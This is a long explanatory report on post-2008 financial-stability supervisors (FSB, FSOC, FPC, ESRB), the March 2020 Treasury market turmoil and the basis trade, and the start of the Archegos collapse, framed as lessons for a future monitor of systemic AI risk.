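# Financial shocks that supervisors missed after the 2008 reforms, and what they imply for monitoring AI risk

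## What was built after 2008 to watch the whole financial system

Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of risks to the financial system as a whole, rather than the soundness of each firm. Governments did little of it before the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards they set up an international board, a council in Washington, a committee in London and a European board in Frankfurt to notice dangers that no single supervisor would see. Shocks still caught supervisors unprepared four times between 2020 and 2023. In March 2020 investors around the world sold even government bonds to raise cash. A year later the investment firm Archegos collapsed and left its banks with the losses. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds into a falling market, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed in a matter of days. This record is relevant to AI because a systemic AI monitor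 (a body that watches for AI risks arising across many developers, deployers and users rather than within one company) would have a similar job.

Before 2008 each supervisor oversaw its own firms, and many observers, including some regulators, later blamed gaps between agencies for the weak response to threats that crossed agency boundaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Trouble at non-bank financial firms, such as the securities firm Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, also deepened the crisis. No federal supervisor had held these firms to the standards that banks faced.

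### The bodies and their powers

The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate national authorities and the international bodies that write financial standards. The FSB cannot compel either to act, so it relies on analysis and peer pressure. *Enhancing the Resilience of Non-Bank Financial Intermediation* (FSB, 2021) opens with a notice that the FSB's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

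In the United States, Congress chose a committee to monitor systemic risk rather than the single regulator some people had argued for. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created this committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, here "the Council"). Its ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. The Council cannot impose rules on a firm, a market or a product. If it sees a threat, it can recommend action to the agency with authority over the matter, or ask Congress for a new law if no agency has that authority.

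The Council's one strong power is designation, which places a non-bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Council can designate a firm if its distress, or simply the nature and scale of its business, could threaten financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, with the Treasury Secretary in favor. The statute lists eleven factors to weigh, including the firm's leverage and reliance on short-term funding. A similar procedure covers payment and clearing systems.

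The same act created the Office of Financial Research, a data and research unit inside the Treasury that serves the Council. It can issue rules and subpoenas, but only to collect and standardise data. It must also analyse threats to stability every year and report its findings to Congress, most recently in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

Britain gave more power to its body, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which sits inside the Bank of England and has had statutory powers since 2013. The FPC can direct the country's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, to use tools listed by Parliament, most of which concern bank capital and mortgage lending. It can make recommendations to anyone, and the two regulators must comply with those addressed to them or explain why not. It can also advise the Treasury to move the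 regulatory perimeter, which sets the firms and activities an authority may inspect or direct. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU set up in 2010 and the European Central Bank's president chairs, cannot direct regulators in this way. It issues warnings and recommendations, and whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why not.

| Body | May collect | May publish | May recommend | May order |
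|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Figures that member authorities supply | Monitoring and progress reports | Policies for governments and standard-setters | Nothing |
| US Council | Data from member agencies, and from firms through the Office | Annual report to Congress | Action by agencies or new law, neither binding | Federal Reserve supervision of a designated non-bank |
| Office of Financial Research | Data from financial firms, by rule or subpoena | Annual report, research, risk measures, repo data | Research and advice for the Council | The reporting of data |
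| FPC | Data from the Bank of England and the two regulators | Financial Stability Report, twice a year | Action by anyone; the two regulators comply or explain | Use of listed tools by the two regulators |
| ESRB | Mostly aggregate data; single-firm data on reasoned request | Risk dashboard, annual report, public warnings | Action by EU bodies and national authorities, who act or explain | Nothing |

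The Council has hardly used its powers. The Congressional Research Service counts one formal recommendation to an agency in fifteen years, on money market funds in 2012. The Council designated four non-banks in 2013 and 2014: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and the lending arm of General Electric. None was still designated by the end of 2018, MetLife because it won in court and the others because the Council released them. The Federal Reserve never finished the stricter rules that designation was meant to impose, so no designated non-bank ever had to follow them.

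The Council may have no non-banks under designation because none is dangerous enough any more, although the largest have generally grown since 2018, or because its members doubt that designation does any good. The Congressional Research Service finds more support in the history for a third explanation, that the power to designate proved politically untenable. Prudential had more assets when the Council released it than when the Council designated it. The Council had also designated only four firms, so each could complain, with some justification, that the government had singled it out from its competitors.

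### What the monitoring consists of

The daily work of these bodies has four parts, the first of which is collecting data. Nobody can add up exposures across firms unless the firms report them in the same form and under the same names, so the Office promoted legal entity identifiers, codes that identify the same company in every dataset. The Office also collects figures on repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells bonds and agrees to buy them back. Clearing houses and clearing banks can supply the figures for part of that market, but the Office has to gather the figures itself for deals that two parties make directly.

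Regular reports on vulnerabilities are the second part, and the one the public sees. The Council's annual report has typically run to hundreds of pages and covered many of the same topics every year. It usually advised the agencies to keep watching or to continue what they were already doing. The Congressional Research Service writes that "by identifying every potential threat, nothing is prioritized."

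Supervisors also use stress tests, which calculate what a specified severe shock would do to a firm or to the system. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England both run them on large banks. The results apply only to the shock in the scenario and the firms tested. US law would require some form of stress test for a designated non-bank, but no non-bank has held that designation since 2018.

The fourth element is warnings and orders, which these bodies use to change somebody's behaviour based on the first three. Most of them can issue warnings but few can issue orders, as the table shows.

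All four parts focus on vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a standing weakness that would amplify a shock, and the shock that sets it off is called a trigger. For example, a fund that borrows overnight to hold thirty-year bonds is always vulnerable, and news that drives bond prices down is a trigger. The bodies do not try to predict triggers. The FSB's stated aim is a system that can withstand a shock "irrespective of the source", and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, writes in FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) that stability analysis has historically centred on finding vulnerabilities. It is therefore fairer to judge a monitor by whether it knew of the weakness than by whether it predicted when the shock would come.

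### Leverage, margin and forced sales

The weakness most often involves leverage, which means using borrowing or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to gain exposure larger than the investor's own capital. An investor who has $50, borrows another $50 and buys $100 of bonds has leverage of two.

Repo is a common way to borrow against bonds. An investor sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. Lenders usually advance a little less than the bond is worth, and this gap, called the haircut, limits leverage. At a haircut of 2 per cent, $2 of the investor's own money supports $100 of bonds, which is leverage of fifty. If lenders raise the haircut to 4 per cent, the investor must put in another $2 or sell half the bonds, even though their price has not changed.

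The two sides of a derivatives contract protect themselves through margin. With variation margin, the side that has lost pays the other the amount of the change in the contract's value, usually every day. Initial margin is a deposit made at the outset to cover further losses if one side defaults before the other can close the position. Its size depends on how much the price has been moving, so it can rise in a turbulent market even for an investor who has lost nothing. A margin call is a demand for cash or collateral to meet either kind of margin.

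For bonds, a rule of thumb gives the size of the loss. A bond's price falls when its yield rises (the yield is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds to maturity), and

percentage fall in price ≈ duration × rise in yield

percentage loss of capital ≈ leverage × duration × rise in yield

Duration is roughly the average wait, in years, for a bond's payments, so it is higher for long-dated bonds. A basis point, the unit for changes in yields, is one hundredth of a percentage point.

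If the investor's $100 of bonds, bought with $50 of capital and $50 of debt, have a duration of 20, a rise in yields of one percentage point (100 basis points) cuts their price by about 20 per cent. (This rule overstates large falls; for a bond with a single payment twenty years away, the exact fall is nearer 18 per cent.) The bonds are now worth $80 and the debt is still $50, so the capital has shrunk to $30, a loss of 40 per cent. Leverage has risen from 2 to about 2.7 without the investor doing anything. To bring it back to 2, the investor must sell $20 of bonds and use the proceeds to repay debt.

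With leverage of four instead, $25 of capital supports the same $100 of bonds, and the same rise in yields reduces that capital to $5. Returning to leverage of four then requires selling $60 of the remaining $80 of bonds. With leverage of five, the rise in yields eliminates all $20 of capital.

One investor can usually make such sales without affecting others. If many investors hold the same bonds with the same leverage, their sales lower the price further, which forces them to sell more. This is called a forced-sale spiral. Quarles (2020), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described how margin calls add to it in *The Financial Stability Board's Roadmap for Addressing NBFI Vulnerabilities* (NBFI is non-bank financial intermediation). He explained that forced sales make prices more volatile, volatility brings larger margin calls, and the holders sell more to raise the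 cash. Dealers, the firms that normally buy when others want to sell, hit internal and regulatory limits on how much they can hold. Investors who might otherwise buy at the lower prices may stay away.

None of this requires a bad loan. It can happen even when the bonds are the safest in the country and every borrower has a sensible plan to sell some if prices fall. A supervisor has to look across firms, not just at one, to see that they all have the same plan.

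### How the bodies stand in 2026

The sharpest change since 2025 has been at the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). By September 2025, staff had been modifying the Council's workstreams to align with the economic agenda of its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to its minutes (FSOC, 2025). In his December letter for the annual report, Bessent argued that monitoring vulnerabilities is important but not enough, because stability also depends on economic growth and economic security. The Council will therefore examine whether financial regulation itself undermines stability by holding back growth. It also formed working groups on market resilience, household finances and AI, and a workstream on crisis preparedness.

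Bessent defended the shift before the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026. He said in *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* that the Council used to describe nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability, and that the new report tunes out "the white noise". The Congressional Research Service nearly agrees with him on this. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of weakening guardrails and called private credit (lending by funds rather than banks) a "ticking time bomb", according to IANS's *US shifts financial stability focus to economic growth, household security*. Atkins (2025), the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had already given an assurance in *Remarks Before the US Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the focus on growth would not diminish the monitoring of stability.

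The staffing plans make that assurance harder to accept. The Treasury's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would cut the Office of Financial Research from 196 full-time posts to 72, though the Congressional Research Service cautions that actual staffing has typically differed from what was proposed. A growth objective is less worrying in itself. British law gives the FPC one but ranks it below stability, whereas Bessent defines stability to include growth.

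The Council is also rewriting its guidance on how it uses its designation power, and voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish a draft (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Under the draft (Federal Register, 2026), the Council would first look for ways to deal with a risky activity across all firms, and would consider a single firm only if that failed. It would have to show that the benefits of designation justify the costs. A "threat" to stability would mean the threat of an impairment that could inflict severe damage on the broader economy, whereas the 2023 framework referred to events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity. These changes would restrict the Council, but another would let it notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask for a written answer by a set date.

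The cost-benefit test includes an estimate of how likely the firm is to get into distress. This makes some sense, because the expected benefit of a precaution depends on the odds of needing it. But it moves the Council from assessing what would happen if a firm failed towards forecasting whether it will, which is much harder. The change may matter little in practice, because there is no public record of the Council starting a designation since 2014, even under the looser guidance of 2023. In July 2026 the Council was still working to finalise the draft, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

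The Federal Reserve Board is also changing its stress tests. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging spares banks sudden jumps from one year to the next, but a bad result counts for only half in the year it appears.

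The Council met again on 29 September. It heard that the financial system "remains resilient" and approved a $9.3 million budget for fiscal 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

### Four questions for each episode

A failure in any of the four parts of such a system can let a shock through, so the same four questions apply to each episode from 2020 to 2023.

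Whether the weakness was on record depends partly on whether anyone had described the mechanism as well as the sector. One line in a long report is weak evidence of foresight if the report covers everything.

Perhaps no single authority held the data. Two agencies may each have had part of it, or the firm may have been outside the regulatory perimeter.

Did tests cover a shock of that size and speed? Speed matters because a fund with a week to raise cash can survive a fall in prices that would ruin it if it had only a day.

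The Council has always had the legal power to designate non-banks, but it has not used that power since 2014.

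## The dash for cash in March 2020

The first of the four episodes began outside the financial system, with the spread of Covid-19. In less than a month, investors went from paying record prices for shares to selling US government bonds, which they normally buy when they are frightened.

### From a flight to safety to a sale of everything

Share prices in the United States and continental Europe peaked on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. Two days later Italy announced local lockdowns, and investors began selling shares and riskier corporate bonds and buying government bonds. Markets usually behave this way in bad times, a pattern known as a flight to safety. The yield on the ten-year Treasury, the benchmark US government bond, fell from around 1.5 per cent in early February to 0.57 per cent on 9 March as its price rose steeply. Trading was hectic but still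 orderly that day, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020).

The pattern changed at about the time the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, on 11 March. Companies that expected to lose much of their revenue, funds whose investors were withdrawing money, and traders with margin calls to meet all wanted cash. They sold whatever they could, including Treasuries. The ten-year yield rose by 64 basis points between 9 and 18 March (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021, *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020*). For a note with a duration of about nine years, that means the price of the world's standard safe asset fell by nearly 6 per cent in seven trading days. A summary of her work in *Bond markets and central banks*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, rules out the two usual explanations for such a rise in yields, higher expected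 inflation and a greater risk of default.

Sellers also found fewer buyers. Market depth, the volume of orders waiting near the current price, fell 93 per cent below its February average for the ten-year Treasury and 76 per cent below for the thirty-year. Both levels were the lowest on record, according to International Monetary Fund figures that the Financial Stability Board cites.

On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by a full percentage point and announced purchases of $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. The next day the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 12 per cent, its worst day since 1987. The Federal Reserve then announced more measures almost daily, including loans to dealers, to banks that bought assets from money market funds, and to foreign central banks that needed dollars. On 23 March it promised to buy Treasuries "in the amounts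 needed" and said it would also buy corporate bonds. Share prices stopped falling on 18 March in Europe and on 23 March in the US, and the worst of the turmoil was over by early April.

The Federal Reserve had to buy Treasuries to turn the market around. Vissing-Jorgensen found that yields responded more to these purchases, which the Federal Reserve stepped up on 19 March, than to announcements. Corporate bond prices, by contrast, began to recover on 23 March, seven weeks before the Federal Reserve bought any corporate bonds in the market. A promise to buy bonds may be enough for investors who are afraid to buy, but it doesn't give cash to holders who need it by the next day, so they still have to sell.

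The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter of 2020, more than in any of its three purchase programmes after the 2008 crisis. The G7 central banks together added $7 trillion to their assets in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman Brothers failed.

### How the need for cash spread

Some of the earliest pressure came through money market funds. These funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw on any day, so many companies treat them like a bank account. Government funds hold government debt, while prime funds hold riskier debt, including commercial paper, which is unsecured borrowing by companies for days or months.

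Under US rules written after 2008, a prime money market fund could charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 per cent of the total. The rule was meant to stop runs, but it gave investors a reason to leave before their fund reached that threshold. Investors withdrew $125 billion from prime funds in March 2020, or 11 per cent of the funds' assets. Withdrawals were about 30 per cent from publicly offered institutional funds and about 9 per cent from retail funds. A fund that held only the minimum buffer would have used up all of it to meet withdrawals of 30 per cent.

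Quarles compared this run with the one in 2008, when investors rushed to withdraw at a fixed price before the fund had to lower it. In 2020 they seem to have feared the fees and suspensions instead. If so, part of the remedy for the 2008 run helped to cause the one in 2020. No fund imposed a fee or a suspension, but the outflows ended only with the help of the Federal Reserve's facility of 18 March.

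As investors withdrew money from prime funds, the funds stopped buying commercial paper with more than a few days to run. The companies that had borrowed from these funds turned to credit lines that their banks had promised them. European and American companies drew at least $124 billion in two weeks. Meanwhile, more than $800 billion flowed into government money market funds. The financial system had plenty of cash, but its holders wanted to keep it in the safest, shortest-term assets.

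Margin calls added to the demand for cash. Initial margin rose mostly between 6 and 13 March, early enough to have helped start the dash for cash. Some clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade, more than doubled the initial margin they held from one quarter to the next. Most clearing houses have safeguards that keep margin higher in calm markets so that it rises less in volatile ones, but in March these held back the increase for only a few days. Variation margin was larger each day, but it only moves cash between traders, whereas initial margin ties cash up at the clearing house, at least until the clearing house reinvests it.

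In a first comparison, the Financial Stability Board found that the increase in initial margin equalled only 2 to 3 per cent of the cash that banks had available. This comparison could understate the importance of margin, because a hedge fund with a payment due the next morning cannot use a bank's spare cash unless the bank lends it. The aggregate figure does not show how many funds were in that position.

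Dealers, mostly owned by large banks, absorbed the sales at first and then reached their internal and regulatory limits. One regulatory limit was the leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to their total exposures. Under this rule, a Treasury requires as much capital as a risky loan of the same size. There were also practical obstacles, such as traders working from home for the first time with poor connections. The Financial Stability Board lists all of these factors but does not determine how much each contributed.

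### The Treasury basis trade

Some of the bonds that dealers had to absorb came from hedge funds that held a position called the basis trade. The trade profits from a small difference between the price of a Treasury and the price of a future on it, rather than from a bet on interest rates. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.

The difference exists because many asset managers prefer futures to bonds. Their demand keeps futures slightly expensive relative to the bonds, as the Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Funds’ Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion* (2026) explains. A hedge fund can sell them the future, buy the bond, and deliver the bond when the contract ends.

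An example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. It leaves out coupons and the seller's right to choose which of several bonds to deliver. A fund buys Treasuries with a face value of $1 billion at $100 per $100 of face value, and sells futures to deliver them in three months at $100.50. The difference is worth $5 million. Borrowing the money in the repo market for three months at 1.6 per cent a year costs about $4 million, so the fund stands to make about $1 million whatever happens to bond prices in the meantime.

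The $1 million profit is 0.1 per cent of the $1 billion position, so the trade is worth doing only with high leverage. With a 1 per cent haircut, the repo lender advances $990 million and the fund supplies $10 million. The fund also deposits $10 million with the clearing house as initial margin on the futures. It therefore has $20 million in the trade and is leveraged 50 to 1, so a $1 million profit is a 5 per cent return in three months.

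A fall in bond prices normally doesn't hurt the fund, because it gains about as much on the futures it has sold. But suppose investors everywhere are selling bonds for cash, and the bond falls to $98 while the future falls only to $99.50. The fund loses $20 million on the bonds but gains only $10 million on the futures. The clearing house also doubles the initial margin because prices have become more volatile.

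| $ million | At the start | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bonds | 1,000 | 980 |
| Repo debt | 990 | 990 |
| Margin deposited at the outset | 10 | 10 |
| Gain on the futures | 0 | 10 |
| The fund's capital | 20 | 10 |
| Capital needed for the haircut and initial margin | 20 | 29.8 |

The fund has $10 million and needs $29.8 million. If it cannot raise the rest, it can keep only about $336 million of bonds on the new terms. It must sell the other two-thirds and buy back the matching futures. Its sales push bond prices down and its purchases push futures prices up, which widens the gap between the two and increases the losses of every other fund with the same trade.

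With enough spare cash, the same fund could have waited three months, delivered the bonds at $100.50 and taken its profit, as long as it could keep borrowing at the same rate.

Real funds had more room than this hypothetical one. The Financial Stability Board estimates that funds unwound almost $90 billion of basis trades in March 2020. Figures in *Decomposing Hedge Funds’ U.S. Treasury Exposures*, a Federal Reserve note (Monin, 2026), imply a peak of a little over $400 billion in early 2020, so the funds closed roughly a fifth of their basis trades.

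Researchers disagree about why hedge funds sold Treasuries. The Financial Stability Board's review says that some funds had difficulty renewing their borrowing, and the economist Di Maggio, in *The Role of Hedge Funds in the 2020 Treasury Market Turmoil*, says that banks abruptly withdrew repo funding. But Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2024), in *LTCM Redux?*, used confidential regulatory filings that match each fund to its lenders, and found that the average hedge fund trading Treasuries cut both its holdings and its short positions by about 25 per cent in March while its repo borrowing hardly changed. Haircuts did not rise, loans did not get shorter, and the largest dealers' daily lending to hedge funds increased during the month.

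Kruttli and colleagues point to the funds' own risk limits instead. On average the funds had estimated that they would lose more than 4.7 per cent in only one month out of twenty. In March they lost 10 per cent. Those close to their limits before the crisis sold more, and on average the funds ended the month with 20 per cent more cash. Investors withdrew less than 2 per cent of the funds' value over the quarter, though managers may have expected further withdrawals. Funds that specialised in the basis trade also had to post much more margin than other Treasury funds.

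This evidence is better than the evidence for the other accounts because it covers how much each fund borrowed from each of its lenders. It also implies that monitoring is harder, because funds decided to sell based on their own internal limits. A supervisor watching for lenders cutting off credit would have seen almost nothing.

### Which sellers mattered most

Foreign holders, hedge funds and bond mutual funds all sold Treasuries. Researchers disagree about which of them disrupted the market, and the answer affects whom to regulate.

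Foreign holders sold the most, with record net sales of almost $300 billion in March. Central banks and other official institutions made about a fifth of those sales, perhaps to raise dollars for their own banks or to support their currencies. But large sales came from offshore financial centres, where some hedge funds are legally based, so "foreign holders" and "hedge funds" overlap. *Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) likewise includes both central banks and hedge funds in its "rest of the world" group.

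The Financial Stability Oversight Council named US mutual funds among the largest recorded sellers of Treasuries. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, replied that foreigners had sold about three times as much as its own estimate for bond mutual funds. Its daily survey data also showed the Treasury market badly dislocated several days before bond funds sold much. The association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is stronger than its point about totals, because the quarterly accounts the Council probably relied on cannot show who sold on which day.

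Estimates for hedge funds range from $90 billion of basis trades to $94–117 billion of total sales, the latter from an analysts' newsletter, *2020 UST March Madness*. Di Maggio considers their positions "far too small" to have been the main cause, and the Managed Funds Association, which lobbies for hedge funds, makes the same claim in the same words. The association also says the Federal Reserve showed that hedge funds were not the "primary driver". But the Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2020, quoted in Tooze (2020), said only that "so far" the evidence for them as the primary driver "remains weak". It also said that hedge fund sales may have contributed notably to the volatility.

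Foreign holders probably sold the most Treasuries, but the amount sold doesn't fully measure a group's effect on the market. Hedge funds that trade on price gaps are supposed to buy when a gap opens. Kruttli and colleagues found that they took liquidity out of the market when they would normally supply it. When such a fund sells, the market loses a buyer as well as gaining a seller, and sales totals don't include the lost buying.

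The dispute shows above all how little the authorities could see. According to Kruttli and colleagues, neither traders nor the agencies could tell at the time whether hedge funds were supporting the Treasury market or selling into it. The funds' regulatory filings arrive after the event and combine bonds with derivatives in one figure. The US national accounts have often put hedge funds in the "household" sector. There was almost no data on repo loans agreed directly between two parties, the kind hedge funds mostly use. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research body, concluded that policymakers lacked the trade and ownership records to establish where the selling had come from.

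### What was on record beforehand

The FSB wrote in its 2021 progress report that earlier work had identified many of the weaknesses. This is true, but some warnings fitted what happened much more closely than others.

Money market funds were the clearest case. They had suffered a run in 2008, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2012 recommendation had been about them. Supervisors knew the sector and the mechanism, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had used its power to change the rules, but the funds still needed rescuing in March 2020.

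Warnings about hedge funds and other leveraged investors were more general. Leverage makes a fund sensitive to prices and to short-term funding, so it may have to unwind its positions suddenly. The Financial Stability Board's 2020 review cites its own January 2017 recommendations on asset management for this point, along with Bank of England stability reports from December 2015, November 2018 and December 2019. This description fits a basis trader in March 2020, but it also fits almost any leveraged fund in any market, and a supervisor could not have worked out from it that Treasuries would be hard to sell.

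More detailed studies often covered markets other than government bonds. Bank of England researchers simulated in 2017 how withdrawals from investment funds would affect the corporate bond market. The Financial Stability Board's report of December 2019 dealt with loans to heavily indebted companies. Corporate bond funds did have record outflows in March 2020, so the simulation was relevant, but the failure that most alarmed central banks was in government bonds, which investors relied on for safety. Quarles headed that part of his speech "A Surprise in Government Bond Markets".

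The Federal Reserve's two stability reports of 2019 tracked hedge fund borrowing as one item in a broad survey of leverage. The underlying filings showed that in mid-2019 the 25 largest US hedge funds accounted for half of the industry's borrowing but less than 14 per cent of its net assets. Those funds were a starting point for finding markets that a few firms could move.

The closest precedent for March 2020 was a small crisis in September 2019. On the 17th, the main overnight repo rate jumped above 5 per cent, from about 2.4 per cent the day before, after corporate tax payments and the settlement of new Treasuries drained cash from lenders at the same time. The Federal Reserve had to lend into the market. The episode exposed a specific weakness in repo lending against Treasuries, since dealers did not step in even at very profitable rates. The obvious lesson was that repo funding might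 dry up. Repo rates did rise again in March 2020, but according to Kruttli and colleagues, hedge funds could still get repo loans and sold their bonds anyway. A supervisor who had prepared for a repeat of September would therefore have prepared for a somewhat different failure.

The stress tests of the time covered banks, which held up. No one had run a comparable test of how severe the strain would be if foreign central banks, hedge funds and mutual funds all sold Treasuries in the same two weeks. The Financial Stability Board called the breadth of the shock unprecedented, which is a reasonable excuse for missing the trigger. It is a weaker excuse for missing the risk in money market funds, whose investors had behaved in much the same way in 2008.

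### Whether the reforms only moved the risk

Non-banks held 42 per cent of global financial assets in 2008 and almost half by the time of the pandemic. Investment funds alone grew from about $21 trillion to $53 trillion between 2008 and 2018. Critics of the post-2008 reforms argue that they caused this growth. They say stricter rules made bank lending more expensive, so borrowers turned to bond markets and funds. The same rules made it less attractive for banks to hold bonds for trading, so bond markets far outgrew the dealers who were supposed to keep them working. In their view, the reforms moved risk out of banks to places where supervisors had less information and authority.

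The Financial Stability Board accepts part of this. It lists the higher cost of bank finance as one possible reason for the growth of non-banks, along with ageing populations that save more, low interest rates and rising asset prices. It also says that the financial system now depends more on being able to sell assets quickly.

Defenders of the reforms point to what banks did in March. They paid out on credit lines and, in the United States alone, took in about $476 billion of new deposits. Few people worried that a large bank would fail, so lending between financial firms did not freeze as it had in 2008. Kruttli and colleagues found that the most heavily regulated global banks provided 11 to 13 per cent more repo funding to their hedge fund clients than other dealers did. How close a bank was to its minimum leverage ratio made no detectable difference to that lending.

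This last result refutes one version of the criticism, that regulation deprived hedge funds of credit. It does not address the claim that regulation made dealers less willing to buy bonds outright. US regulators evidently took that claim seriously, because they temporarily excluded Treasuries from the leverage ratio. Quarles said that banks had withstood the shock "with limited official sector support". That description is fair only by comparison with 2008, because regulators relaxed rules and the Federal Reserve lent to dealers.

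The reforms still seem worthwhile, because a pandemic with failing banks would have been far worse than one with a broken bond market. But firms that cannot borrow from a central bank now faced much of the danger of a sudden need for cash. To help them, the Federal Reserve had to buy the bonds that they and others were selling. It became the backstop, the support that limits damage after prevention fails, for investors it did not supervise. The Financial Stability Board warned that this could encourage them to take the same risks again, expecting another rescue.

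### Reforms since, and the size of the trade now

The Federal Reserve's purchases in 2020 stopped the selling but left the weaknesses in place. In July 2021 the Fed set up a permanent facility that lends cash against Treasuries every day, so that dealers and banks do not have to sell them to raise money. In July 2023 the SEC abolished money market funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way and removed the link between the weekly buffer and fees. It also raised the buffer from 30 to 50 per cent of assets and required institutional prime funds to charge investors who leave on days of heavy withdrawals. These changes address the problem of March 2020 fairly directly, but no run of that size has tested them.

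The Treasury market has been slower to change. In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that will require most Treasury repos, and many purchases and sales, to go through a clearing house. Repo haircuts on the basis trade are low and sometimes zero, according to Monin, so a clearing house that collects margin from everyone should limit the trade's leverage. It could also make margin calls larger in a crisis. In February 2025 the SEC postponed the deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for purchases and sales and the middle of 2027 for repos. In 2024 the Office of Financial Research adopted a rule to collect data on repos agreed directly between two parties, which had been the largest gap in the record.

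The basis trade has since grown past its earlier peak. Monin estimates that it stood at about $830 billion in September 2025, roughly double its level in early 2020. Hedge funds had borrowed $3 trillion through repo by then, and the 50 largest funds accounted for about 90 per cent of the industry's Treasury exposure, up from 84 per cent at the start of 2023. A related trade that pairs Treasuries with interest rate swaps shrank by about $60 billion during the market stress of April 2025 and recovered within months.

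Growth may not continue at this pace. Hedgeweek reports that asset managers have been cutting their positions in shorter-dated futures, which would narrow the price gap that the trade exploits. The Office of Financial Research estimates that hedge funds held $2 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2025, nearly three times as much as five years earlier. Analysts still have to infer how much of that belongs to the basis trade, because funds do not report bonds and derivatives separately. Recent published estimates range from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion.

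## The collapse of Archegos in March 2021

A year after the dash for cash, a single investor caused losses of about $10 billion at some of the world's largest banks. Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. A family office is a firm that invests one family's wealth. The pandemic had set off the dash for cash, but Archegos collapsed after a few share prices fell in an otherwise calm market.

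Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 and settled allegations of insider trading. It then returned its outside investors' money, changed its name to Archegos and continued with about $500 million. By the end of 2020 it had almost $10 billion, despite drops of 53 per cent in 2017 and 44 per cent in 2019, according to *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

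### How a total return swap works

Archegos built most of its positions with total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank pays its client any rise in the price of a share, plus the dividends, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus a financing fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so it owns them while the client bears the price risk.

As long as the client pays, the share price matters little to the bank, because the swap makes up any loss on the shares. If the client stops paying, the bank has to sell the shares at whatever price the market offers, with only the client's initial margin to cover a loss. From 2019 Credit Suisse asked Archegos for an initial margin of only 7.5 per cent, so $100 million supported about $1.3 billion of shares.

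Credit Suisse also used static margin for these swaps, so the deposit stayed the same in dollars for the life of the contract, which averaged about two years. Suppose a client deposits $7.5 million on a $100 million swap and the share price doubles. The deposit now covers less than 4 per cent of a $200 million position. The bank must also pay the client the $100 million gain as variation margin, which is enough for the deposit on another $1.3 billion of swaps. Banks buy more shares to match the new swaps, and their purchases can push the price up further. One of Archegos's stocks rose 80 per cent in about six weeks in early 2021, and ESMA considers Archegos's own growing position the likely cause.

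None of this appeared in public under Archegos's name. In the United States, an investor who owns more than 5 per cent of a company's shares must disclose the stake, but a swap of this kind does not count as ownership. The banks did disclose the shares they had bought. Journalists at Risk.net later used those filings to estimate that, at the end of 2020, banks held more than 20 per cent of three companies linked to Archegos and more than 40 per cent of a fourth. A reader of the filings could have noticed that banks owned large stakes in these companies, but not that they did so because of one client's swaps. By the end of March 2021 Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies, according to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites.

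Regulators did not get confidential information about Archegos either. Hedge funds send the SEC and the Financial Stability Oversight Council confidential reports on their strategies, but family offices like Archegos do not have to.

### Six modest positions in one company

An example with invented figures shows why it mattered that Archegos used several banks. A company is worth $50 billion, and $1 billion of its shares trade on a normal day. A client takes out a $2 billion swap on the company with each of six banks, and each bank buys $2 billion of the shares. Sellers can unload about $200 million a day, a fifth of normal volume, without moving the price much.

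| | As each bank sees it | Across all six banks |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of the company | 4 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Trading days needed to sell | 10 | 60 |
| Initial margin at 15 per cent | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| Average fall in price while selling | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Loss that margin does not cover | None | $1.8 billion |

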